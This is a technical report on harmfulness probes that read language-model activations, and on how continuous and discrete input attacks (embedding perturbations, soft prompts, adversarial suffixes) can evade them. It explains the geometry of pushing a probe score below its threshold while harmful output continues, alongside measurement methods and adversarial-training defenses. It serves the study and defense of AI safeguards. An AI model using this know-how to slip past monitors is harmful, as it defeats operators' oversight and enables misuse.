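# Continuous and discrete input attacks on language model harmfulness probes

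## What a harmfulness probe reads and what counts as evading it

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether someone is using the model to do harm. Large developers have begun to run such probes alongside other safeguards, mainly to detect misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To evade a probe, an attacker must get the model to write harmful text without triggering the probe. Researchers study how hard this is by optimizing the input. They shift the vectors that represent a prompt's words, add vectors that match no word, or append strings of real tokens.

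### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a stored vector, called the token embedding, for each one. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention step gives each position a weighted mix of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*). The vector that a layer outputs for one token position is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Activations in early layers mostly carry information about local syntax, while those in later layers mostly carry information about meaning and the task.

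A linear probe turns one activation into one number:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The probe's builders fit w and b to activations from prompts labeled harmful or benign, so that the harmful ones score high. This training does not change the language model. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the probe flags any input whose score reaches it. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along that direction, and the points where s equals τ form a flat boundary perpendicular to it.

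Many papers pass the score s through the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the decision, because σ increases with s. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), a paper on physically dangerous instructions, uses a default cut-off of 0.5, which is equivalent to s = 0.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) replace the weighted sum with a small six-layer neural network that gradually narrows the 4,096 inputs to two outputs, harmful and benign. They report 12.6 million parameters, but the layer widths they list give about 13.9 million. Both figures are less than 0.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameter count. The network applies a nonlinear function between layers, so its decision boundary can bend. It can flag two separate regions of activation space without flagging the space between them, which no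 linear probe can do. The direction that lowers the score fastest may also differ from one activation to the next.

### Which tokens and which layers

A prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations at every layer, so the builders of a probe have to choose which activations to read and how to combine them. Reading only the last token of the prompt takes the least computation. Attention can already have gathered information from all the earlier tokens by that point, and the probe can classify the prompt before the model generates any output. Khatri and colleagues read this position at the final layer.

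Averaging over all the tokens is often not the safer choice. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector for injected instructions and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. With text inputs, averaging raised the false positive rate (the share of benign inputs flagged) above 80% on both models in the comparison.

A probe that averages its token scores can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 20 tokens that each score 5, in a file of 10,000 tokens whose other tokens each score −1. The average is about −0.99, so a probe with its threshold at zero doesn't flag the file. Using the highest token score instead would catch the request, but a single high-scoring token in a benign file would then cause a false alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *Building Production-Ready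 Probes For Gemini*, using very long prompts, the benign ones averaging over 900,000 tokens. Their averaged linear probe missed 99% of the attacks planted in long prompts. A probe that took maxima missed none but flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts. The design they selected for further work computes a weighted average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts.

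A probe can also read the tokens that the model generates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's version, a linear probe that scores each token as the company's model, Claude, writes its answer. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the first half of a harmful exchange may be innocent. Training therefore averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and gives most weight to the stretches with the highest harm scores. In use, the probe smooths its scores with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so a single odd token has little effect but a sustained run of high scores triggers an alarm.

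The choice of layer is just as open. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer halfway up the model. The builders of the probe in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* try every layer and keep the one that does best in cross-validation, that is, on slices of the training data held back in turn. Anthropic's probe joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, which for a linear probe amounts to adding up a separate score from each:

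s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b

Cunningham and colleagues found that using all the layers worked better than any smaller selection they tried. This does not show which layers cause harmful behaviour. Kadali and Papalexakis, who trained a classifier for each layer, warn that a layer can separate jailbreaks from benign prompts well without being the layer that makes the jailbreak work.

### Why operators use probes

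The main reason is that probes need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer. A linear probe at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B adds about 4,096 multiplications per token, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters (a separate language model that screens prompts and replies) needs roughly 8 billion. Even the neural network probe of Khatri and colleagues ran in under a millisecond, while the model itself took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output.

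Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the deployed case with the most published detail. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because a defender's question about a known exploit looks much like an attacker's. On a weighted measure of error, their selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade did better still. It uses the probe alone when the score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the remaining prompts, about 8% of the total. The error bars on these rankings are wide. They write that the findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini, but they do not name the design in use. They tested probes only on prompts and leave the monitoring of outputs to future work.

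Anthropic also uses its probe as a first filter. From December 2025 to January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier, and the refusal rate of the two together was 0.05%. Besides saving compute, adding a probe to a classifier caught more than adding a second classifier would have, because the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

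### Thresholds, recall and joint success

The choice of threshold τ depends on which mistakes do more harm. Because attacks are much rarer than benign requests, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing their threshold. Other researchers fix the false positive rate and report recall, the share of harmful cases that the probe flags at the resulting threshold.

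A probe's false positive rate is fixed only for the benign prompts used to set its threshold. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set their probes to block 1% of 805 general instructions, then tested them on 100 benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. With a middle-layer probe, 26 of the 100 prompts went unanswered, compared with 8 when the model ran on its own.

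Suppose a probe's threshold allows a false positive rate of 1%, so it may flag 10 out of 1,000 benign prompts. An attacker makes 400 attempts, and the model gives harmful output on 100 of them. The probe flags 95 of those 100, so its recall is 95%. The other five are joint successes, meaning that the model gives harmful output and the probe stays below its threshold on the same input. The remaining 300 attempts end in refusals or harmless answers, and the probe flags 210 of them.

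| | Probe flags | Probe stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Refusal or harmless answer | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 305 | 95 | 400 |

Only the five attempts that produced harmful text without being flagged by the probe count as evasion. The 90 unflagged refusals gave the attacker nothing to use. In the 95 flagged harmful outputs, the model produced harmful text, but the operator is alerted and can stop the reply or send it to a second classifier. Counting every unflagged attempt as a success would give 95 in 400, or 24%, and counting every harmful output would give 25%. The joint success rate, which requires a harmful output and no flag, is 1.25% of attempts or 5% of harmful outputs, and papers differ in which of these denominators they use.

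Knowing the two separate rates does not settle the joint one. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the relation out for two safeguards that fail on one input, and it holds for any pair of yes-or-no events with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, the probability of harmful output, p₁, is 0.25, and the probability of a quiet probe, p₂, is 0.2375. If the two events were independent, about 24 attempts would produce both. Only five did, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about −0.25. Harmful outputs and quiet probes therefore coincide less often than they would by chance, as they should if the probe works.

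Evasion requires a single input that elicits harmful text without triggering the probe. If an attacker has one prompt that elicits the harmful text but triggers the probe, and another for the same request that doesn't trigger the probe but that the model refuses, neither prompt counts as evasion. This requirement is easy to overlook, and Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described defenses as failing on the same inputs when the inputs differed.

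Successful evasions are harder to count for probes that read prompts, because these probes classify a prompt before there is any output to judge. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which detects jailbreak prompts from activations, treats whether a prompt actually elicits a harmful answer as out of scope. The miss rate on prompts is still a useful upper bound, since the share of attempts that both evade the probe and elicit a harmful answer cannot exceed the share the probe misses.

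Evaluations also need a judge of which outputs are harmful, usually another language model. The grader that Alotaibi and Ahmed used gave different verdicts on repeat calls with identical prompts 4.7% of the time. It abstained on 240 of 8,003 responses. A second model later classified 167 of those as harmful, so counting every abstention as a failed attack would have made the defenses look more effective than they were.

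### How well probes catch ordinary jailbreaks

Harmful requests are easier for a probe to detect when they are undisguised. Khatri and colleagues report 98.5% recall on the WildJailbreak dataset, but they used only its undisguised requests and left out the jailbreaks. Recall was 81% on two other datasets of harmful material, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested whether last-token probes trained only on plain prompts still flag harmful requests placed inside published jailbreak templates. It used one probe for each of three open models and took the requests from outside the training data. The probes flagged about 95% of the requests without templates. With templates, they flagged 87% for Mistral-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 64% for OLMo3-7B. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed requests but would also increase the false positive rate, which is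 already high. The probes flagged between 23% and 36% of the benign prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Wherever Doda could locate the original request inside a missed jailbreak, the same probe scored those tokens as harmful and the end of the prompt as benign. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every jailbreak but also flagged every XSTest prompt. A statistical model of how activations change from token to token recovered roughly 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts, although Doda offers it as a diagnostic and had not tested it against attackers who adapt. Making the probe wider did not reliably help. Part of the reason seems to be geometric. Doda found that only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts lies in directions that the probe's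 first layer can register.

Google's results are better, and they vary widely with the probe's design. Kramár and colleagues applied a list of existing jailbreak methods to harmful cyber prompts. Their selected probe missed 2.4% of the resulting prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier missed 8.7%, and the averaged linear probe missed 70%. The 70% figure may overstate how often linear probes in general miss such prompts. On public datasets, the same training set-up produced linear probes that performed much worse than an ordinary logistic regression, and Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to settings tuned for larger probes. The selected probe missed 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, so 2.4% is not its general miss rate.

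Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring joint success directly. They ran Anthropic's probe over about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract weapons-related information, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. An attack succeeded only if the full answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it. About 1.4% succeeded. They note that this rule may understate the danger. An alarm near the end of an answer counts as a successful defense even if most of the text has already reached the user. The testers had also written these attacks earlier, against other safeguards.

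The rate of joint success, where a prompt both gets past the probe and draws harmful output, can differ greatly from what the block rate suggests, even without any optimization. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. Only 3% of attempts ended in harmful output, because the model refused most of the eleven requests that got past the probe. Without the probe, the figure was 7%. The probe thus seems to have stopped about four in seven of the requests that the model would have answered, a much smaller share than 89 in 100, though this estimate rests on a handful of cases. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attached the same ready-made string of tokens, not tuned to the probe, to every request, the probe blocked only 22 of 100. Harmful output got through on 29% of attempts, against 32% with no probe. On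 Llama-2-7b-chat, a probe retrained for that model blocked 93 of 100 such prompts.

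## Perturbed embeddings, soft prompts and token suffixes

An attacker can optimize the input against the probe instead of using a ready-made string like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed used. How well this works depends first on which inputs the attacker is allowed to choose from.

### What may vary and what stays fixed

After the lookup step, a prompt of n tokens is a table of numbers with n rows, one per token, and d columns. All the attacks compared here change only this table, not the weights of the model or the probe.

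An embedding perturbation shifts the existing rows and adds none. If E(vᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th token, the model receives

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

Each δᵢ is a vector of d numbers, ‖δᵢ‖ is its Euclidean norm, and the radius ε is the farthest a row may move. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) limits each token's shift separately. *MixAT* (2025), which builds on that work, limits the shift of the whole table instead, so the radii in the two papers are not comparable. If each of the n rows moves by ε, the whole table moves by ε√n, or 10ε for a 100-token prompt.

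A soft prompt leaves the existing embedding rows unchanged and adds k new ones, whose entries can take any value. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, give its size as the number of rows times the embedding dimension. For their largest model, five rows contain 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per row.

A hard-token suffix also adds k rows, but each must be copied from a row in the model's embedding table, so the attacker picks k tokens from a vocabulary of V. The version that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made standard keeps the user's request intact and doesn't require the added tokens to form readable text.

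The position of the new rows affects which activations an attack can change. In most current chat models, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can change only those at the suffix and after it, which is where a last-token probe reads. An embedding perturbation, or a soft prompt placed before the request, can change the activations of the request itself. In ordinary text generation, Li and Liang (2021, *Prefix-Tuning*) found that trained vectors placed between the input and output did slightly worse than vectors placed before both, probably because the vectors in the middle could influence only the output.

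A fluency constraint narrows the choice of suffix to likely text. A common way to state it uses perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/k) Σ log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the i-th added token and p is the probability that the language model assigns to it. The constraint allows only suffixes whose perplexity is at most some limit B.

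### How large the three sets are

Take k = 16, d = 4,096 and V = 128,256. A soft prompt then has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 real coordinates. The number of possible suffixes is

128,256¹⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁸¹

or roughly 10⁸². That is a huge number, but it is finite, and the suffixes are isolated points in the 65,536-dimensional space of soft prompts. A soft prompt drawn at random from any continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Storage gives another comparison. It takes 272 bits to specify one suffix, while one soft prompt, at 16 bits per coordinate, takes about a million.

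A limit on perplexity greatly reduces the number of possible suffixes. A suffix of k tokens with perplexity at most B has a probability of at least 1/Bᵏ. The probabilities of all suffixes of length k add up to at most 1, so at most Bᵏ of them can pass. For k = 16, a loose limit of B = 100 allows at most 10³² suffixes, or about one in every 5 × 10⁴⁹ of the original set.

| | What may vary | What stays fixed | Size with the numbers above |
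|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | The n existing rows, each within radius ε | The number of rows | n × 4,096 coordinates, all bounded |
| Soft prompt | k added rows, without limit | The original prompt | 65,536 coordinates |
| Hard-token suffix | The choice of k vocabulary entries | The original prompt and the embedding table | About 10⁸² strings |
| Suffix with a fluency constraint | The same choice, among likely strings | The same, plus a limit on perplexity | At most 10³² strings for B = 100 |

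An attack with more coordinates is not necessarily stronger. A perturbation of a 100-token prompt has 409,600 coordinates, over six times as many as the soft prompt, but it may be much weaker because each token's embedding must stay close to its original value.

A finite set of suffixes also limits which outputs are possible. If a model always picks its most likely next token, each suffix leads to exactly one answer. There are V times as many 17-token answers as 16-token suffixes, so for any given request, most 17-token answers have no 16-token suffix that produces them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a version of this for models that sample their output at random. The limit matters less for jailbreaks than for tasks with a single right answer, because many different harmful texts would usually satisfy an attacker.

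### Why the best soft prompt is at least as good as the best suffix

Let J(r) measure how well the added rows r serve the attacker. It could be the probability of joint success.

Take any suffix t₁, …, tₖ. The model looks up its tokens and obtains the rows E(t₁), …, E(tₖ). These are k lists of d real numbers, so they are also a soft prompt of length k. Everything the model and the probe compute depends on the rows alone. The same rows in the same position therefore give the same activations, the same probe score and the same chances of each output, and J has the same value whether the rows came from tokens or from a free choice of numbers. Every suffix is thus one of the available soft prompts, and the best option in a set cannot be worse than the best option in a part of that set:

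best J over fluent suffixes ≤ best J over all suffixes ≤ best J over soft prompts

(Strictly, the last term is a least upper bound, since a continuous set may not contain a best point.) Li and Liang gave the same argument for ordinary tasks. They wrote the relation between tokens and free vectors as a strict inequality, but the argument alone does not rule out equality.

The result holds only for the same length, position, model and measure of success, so it does not show that 16 free vectors beat a suffix of 100 tokens. It also compares the best inputs that exist, which a search may not find. An attacker could always start from a good suffix and keep it if the search finds nothing better, but a search that starts elsewhere may end with a soft prompt that is worse than the suffix. The argument also fails if another safeguard, such as a guard model, takes the text itself as input, because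 a soft prompt has no text.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random. They then looked for a six-token prefix that would make the network predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With two possible tokens, they could test all 64 prefixes. None gave the best possible predictions, but a soft prefix of six vectors did.

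The soft prefix appears to put the network into a state that no six real flips would produce. After h heads in m flips, an ideal predictor for this training data gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(m + 2). After six flips, this probability can be 12.5% or 25%, but not 20%, and it keeps changing as new flips arrive. In theory, a long enough token sequence would also work, so the soft prefix's advantage applies when comparing prefixes of the same length.

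Genewein and colleagues also tested two kinds of prefix that were less constrained than tokens but more constrained than fully free vectors. One allowed mixtures of the two tokens, and the other allowed any pair of numbers in place of a token. Both reached only a small part of the 128-dimensional embedding space, and neither matched the fully free vectors.

Free vectors still could not produce every behaviour. When the target was an even mixture of two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 80%, no prefix of six vectors reached the best possible predictions, and neither did a soft prefix of 25. Retraining the network's weights did reach them. The networks were tiny and the task was harmless, so the size of the gap does not carry over to chat models. But the experiment shows that the inequality can be strict, and that a soft prompt is limited by what the network can already do.

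### Why a small perturbation may contain no other token

Embedding perturbations do not fit into this chain. Replacing a token v with v′ changes its row from E(v) to E(v′), and the perturbation set includes that change only if the distance between the two embeddings is at most ε. If no replacement at any position is that close, the original prompt is the only real text in the set.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius in their defensive training at 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. Two embeddings of equal length m that point θ degrees apart are separated by a distance of 2m·sin(θ/2), which is at most 0.1m only if the angle is less than about 5.7 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, which puts the embeddings about 1.41m apart, or 14 times the larger radius. In real models, related tokens cluster and embedding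 lengths vary, so a few pairs may be within the radius. Depending on the model's embedding table, a particular prompt may have no such neighbour.

However, if the radius ε exceeds the greatest distance between any two token embeddings, the set of perturbed embeddings contains every rewrite of the prompt with the same number of tokens, and the nesting argument applies to those rewrites. The set still excludes prompts with an added suffix, because a perturbation doesn't lengthen the input.

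Results from continuous attacks on a probe therefore do not automatically apply to discrete attacks, or vice versa. Finding a perturbation that evades the probe does not prove that any real text evades it. A probe that withstands every perturbation within ε could still be vulnerable to token suffixes, because they lie outside that set.

### One request or many

An attacker can fit an input to a single request or look for one universal input that works across many requests. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) defines both versions for vectors added to a prompt. Suffixes and soft prompts suit universal use because they can be attached to any request. An embedding perturbation, as defined above, normally belongs to one prompt because it has one shift for each of that prompt's tokens.

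Fitting each request separately can only help the attacker. If J_r(s) is the value of input s for request r, then

best average of J_r(s) with one s for all requests ≤ average of the best J_r(s) for each request

since using the same s every time is one of the choices open to an attacker who may vary it. A success rate for single-request inputs is therefore no estimate of what a universal input would achieve. The universal one has practical advantages, though. One search serves many requests, and people who could not have run the search can reuse a suffix. Reuse also helps the operator, who can look for the repeated string or add it to the probe's training data.

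A universal input has to work on requests that the attacker did not use to find it. Yu and colleagues bound how far its success rate on N sample requests can differ from its rate on all requests from the same source. For any prompt of at most L tokens, with probability 1 − η,

difference ≤ (√(8L·ln(V + 1)) + √(½·ln(1/η))) / √N

They conclude that the number of examples must exceed the length of the prompt, apart from factors they treat as minor, but those factors are large in practice. With 16 tokens, the vocabulary above and η = 5%, it takes about 160,000 sample requests to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points. Their second theorem implies that with about 40 requests or fewer, some models have a 16-token prompt that works on nearly the whole sample and on almost no other requests. The two theorems don't settle what happens for sample sizes between those numbers.

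Both theorems concern the worst case, and real models seem to be far from it. Zou and colleagues found suffixes that worked for many requests and also, with varying success, on commercial models they had not used in the search.

The bound depends on the number of possible strings being limited, so it offers no comparable assurance for soft prompts, whose free parameters could in principle memorize a sample. Soft prompts still often generalize well in ordinary tasks. Lester and colleagues found that they performed better than a fully retrained model when the subject area changed. Because that comparison is with retraining, it does not show whether a universal soft prompt transfers better than a universal suffix.

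### Where the three kinds of input came from

Soft prompts began as a substitute for retraining that used fewer resources. In January 2021, Li and Liang trained vectors that served as a prefix in every layer of a model. When they trained only the input vectors, the BLEU score for generated restaurant descriptions, which measures overlap with reference texts, fell from 69.7 to 62.2. Three months later, Lester and colleagues showed that input vectors alone could be enough if the model was large. Their 11-billion-parameter model did as well with a soft prompt as with full retraining on a set of language-understanding tasks.

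Later work uses soft prompts for measurement and defense. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures how accessible an ability is by the length of the soft prompt needed to elicit it. Repeating a single token was easy to elicit, while chess performance kept improving with hundreds of added vectors. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) places a soft prompt after an application's confidentiality instruction so that the model keeps attending to the instruction when a user tries to extract the hidden text around it.

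Automated token search also predates its use against chat models. HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020) used gradients to choose token replacements, in AutoPrompt's case to elicit facts and sentiment judgments from language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied a greedy search of this kind to models with safety training. Their suffixes became a standard test of such training, and defenders began to train models on them. Yu and colleagues later proved that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and they describe this result as the first of its kind.

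Researchers first used embedding perturbations to make language models such as BERT more stable, by training them to give the same answer when their inputs shifted slightly. Schwinn and colleagues applied continuous attacks to openly available chat models with safety training, and found that the attacks bypassed this training and recovered information that developers had tried to delete. They called the method an embedding space attack, but it adds vectors with no size limit to the prompt, so in this report's terms those vectors are soft prompts. Later work on defenses used embedding perturbations with a size limit.

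Xhonneux and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the embeddings had shifted by up to ε. This also made the models more resistant to suffixes and other real-text attacks, using about 1/299 of the computation of an earlier method that trained on suffixes. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which continues this line of research, cites a finding by Fu and colleagues (2025) that training on suffixes of a given length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length.

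The protection does not extend to all real text. *MixAT* tested several defenses on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, against a varied set of attacks. After training on perturbations alone, suffixes succeeded on 5% of requests, but persuasive rephrasings succeeded on 40%, and at least one attack succeeded on 70%. After training on suffixes, no suffix attack succeeded, but rephrasings still succeeded on 65% of requests. *MixAT*'s own method, which applies perturbations to prompts it has already rephrased, cut the share of requests on which any attack succeeded to 15%. The rates are multiples of 2.5%, so they seem to be based on about 40 requests. One of the rephrasing attacks in the test was also used in the method's training, so it is unsurprising that this attack never succeeded. Two other rephrasing attacks that were not used in training also never succeeded, which is better evidence that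 combining perturbations with rephrased prompts protects against more of the text an attacker might send.

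## Why a continuous input can change the output and the probe score separately

Having many possible inputs helps an attacker only if some of them lower the probe's score while the model still produces the harmful output. The score and the output both depend on the input, and the more closely they change together, the harder the probe is to evade.

### The distance to the threshold

Suppose first that an attacker could move an activation directly. For a linear probe with weights w, a shift Δ in the activation changes the score by w·Δ. Among shifts of a given length, the one pointing straight against w lowers the score most, by ‖w‖ times that length. The shortest shift that brings a flagged activation down to the threshold therefore has length

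(s − τ)/‖w‖

With a score s of 3, a threshold τ of 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, this length, (s − τ)/‖w‖, is 1. The probe still flags a score equal to τ, so the attacker must go slightly further. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves the formula for any linear boundary. The margin s − τ does not determine the distance by itself, because multiplying w, b and τ by ten makes the margin ten times as large but leaves the distance and every decision unchanged.

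A random shift has to be much longer than a shift along w to change the probe score by the same amount, because only a small part of it lies along w. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the factor is about √d in d dimensions, or 64 for activations with 4,096 numbers. If someone can pick the best shift within a random 1% of the dimensions, the factor drops to 10. A probe can therefore be stable under random noise even when its activations lie very close to the threshold.

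A linear probe's score also doesn't change with any shift perpendicular to w, so the model's behaviour can change along 4,095 dimensions without affecting the score. Doda's neural network probes have a similar limitation because their first layer reduces 4,096 numbers to 64. That layer would capture about 1.6% of the squared length of a random direction. By the same measure, it captured 2.4% to 3.5% of the difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts, which is not much more than chance, and 9% to 12.6% of the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts.

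### Two gradients and the angle between them

In the attacks compared here, the attacker can change only the input, and the model computes the activation from it. Write the table of input embeddings as one long list of numbers. Two functions of this list matter: the probe score, and the model's tendency to comply, meaning some number that rises as the harmful answer becomes more likely. Each function has a gradient, which points in the direction of its fastest increase and whose length gives the rate. Let a be the gradient of the score and g the gradient of compliance. For a small input shift δ,

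change in score ≈ a·δ

change in compliance ≈ g·δ

Any shift perpendicular to g leaves compliance unchanged to first order, that is, as long as these linear approximations hold. The part of a that is perpendicular to g has length ‖a‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Lowering the score by c with compliance unchanged therefore takes an input shift of length

c/(‖a‖ sin θ)

| Angle θ between a and g | Shift needed when c = 2 and ‖a‖ = 2 |
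|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 30° | 2.00 |
| 10° | 5.76 |
| 1° | 57.3 |
| 0° | No shift is enough |

At 0°, every shift that lowers the score also lowers compliance. Evasion then fails to first order.

At 180° the gradients are also parallel but point in opposite directions, which helps the attacker because lowering the score raises compliance. The attacker only needs to keep compliance from falling, and a shift along −a does this at any angle above 90°. The shift has length c/‖a‖, which is 1 in the example.

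So far, we have assumed that the model already gives the harmful answer, so the attacker only has to keep the probe from flagging it. If the model refuses at first, the same shift must also raise compliance. Suppose each change alone would take a shift of length 1. Achieving both takes a shift of about 1.15 if the angle between the direction that raises compliance and the direction that raises the probe score is 120°, 2 if it is 60°, and 11.5 if it is 10°.

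If the gradients a and g were unrelated, they would be almost perpendicular. For a 100-token prompt with 409,600 input coordinates, the angle between two random directions typically differs from 90° by about a tenth of a degree. But a and g come from the same network, and any computation that affects both the score and the answer can make the angle between them smaller or larger than 90°.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) measured a related angle in three guard models. In the last layer, the direction associated with harmful content was much closer than chance to the direction that raises the model's "unsafe" verdict, but the direction associated with unsafe tool use was not. These angles are between directions in activation space, and they can differ greatly from the angle between a and g because some activation shifts are easier to produce by changing the input than others.

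### Perceived harm and refusal

The angle may be above 90° for some probes, because a model's internal signal for harm can cause it to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in three open chat models, activations at the last token of the user's request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. On Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84°.

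Although the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, adding the harmfulness direction to activations made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests. The effect was much weaker on the other two models. Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from the correct "No" to "Yes", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. The harmfulness direction thus seems to affect how the model judges the request, and the refusal direction mainly its tendency to refuse.

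A probe that reads this harmfulness signal could be vulnerable, because an input that suppressed the signal would lower the probe's score and could also remove a cause of refusal. The probe therefore needs to read something that the harmful answer depends on, not just something that the model uses.

However, many jailbreaks do not suppress the signal. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from it recognized 91% to 100% of the suffix jailbreaks that succeeded against the models, but only 42% to 75% of the successful persuasive rephrasings. None of these jailbreaks targeted the detector.

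Fine-tuning can also change whether a model complies with harmful requests while leaving the harmfulness signal in its activations almost intact. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the strength of this signal changed little. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a probe for harmful requests was about 98% accurate before and after fine-tuning linked to misalignment. This is indirect evidence about evasion, because an attacker who controls only the input cannot change the model's weights as fine-tuning does.

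### Correlation and causal dependence

A probe can learn any signal that accompanies the labels, which might be the requested action, the topic, the phrasing or the source of the data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test, which took all its harmful prompts from one dataset and all its benign prompts from another. A probe could separate them by style alone. If it did, an attacker could lower the score by changing the style, perhaps without changing the harmful answer.

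In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording. Each pair contained one request for a harmful action and one for legitimate work. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. In the three models where Schwarz tried training on matched pairs, the resulting probes could tell the two kinds of request apart. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate them, but training on ordinary prompts had not produced probes that used it.

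A probe that detects topic is not specific to harm, but it may still be hard to evade. A model presumably cannot write working malware without representing something about malware, so removing the topic from the activations would probably spoil the answer. Legitimate security work involves the same topic, so the probe also raises false alarms on it.

To find out whether behaviour depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a feature's direction, removed it from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether behaviour depends on the feature. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered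 the truth of statements perfectly, but adding small amounts of its direction to the activations had no consistent effect on the answers. That test could detect only an increase in truthful answers, because the model gave none before the direction was added.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B while the model judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and then by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

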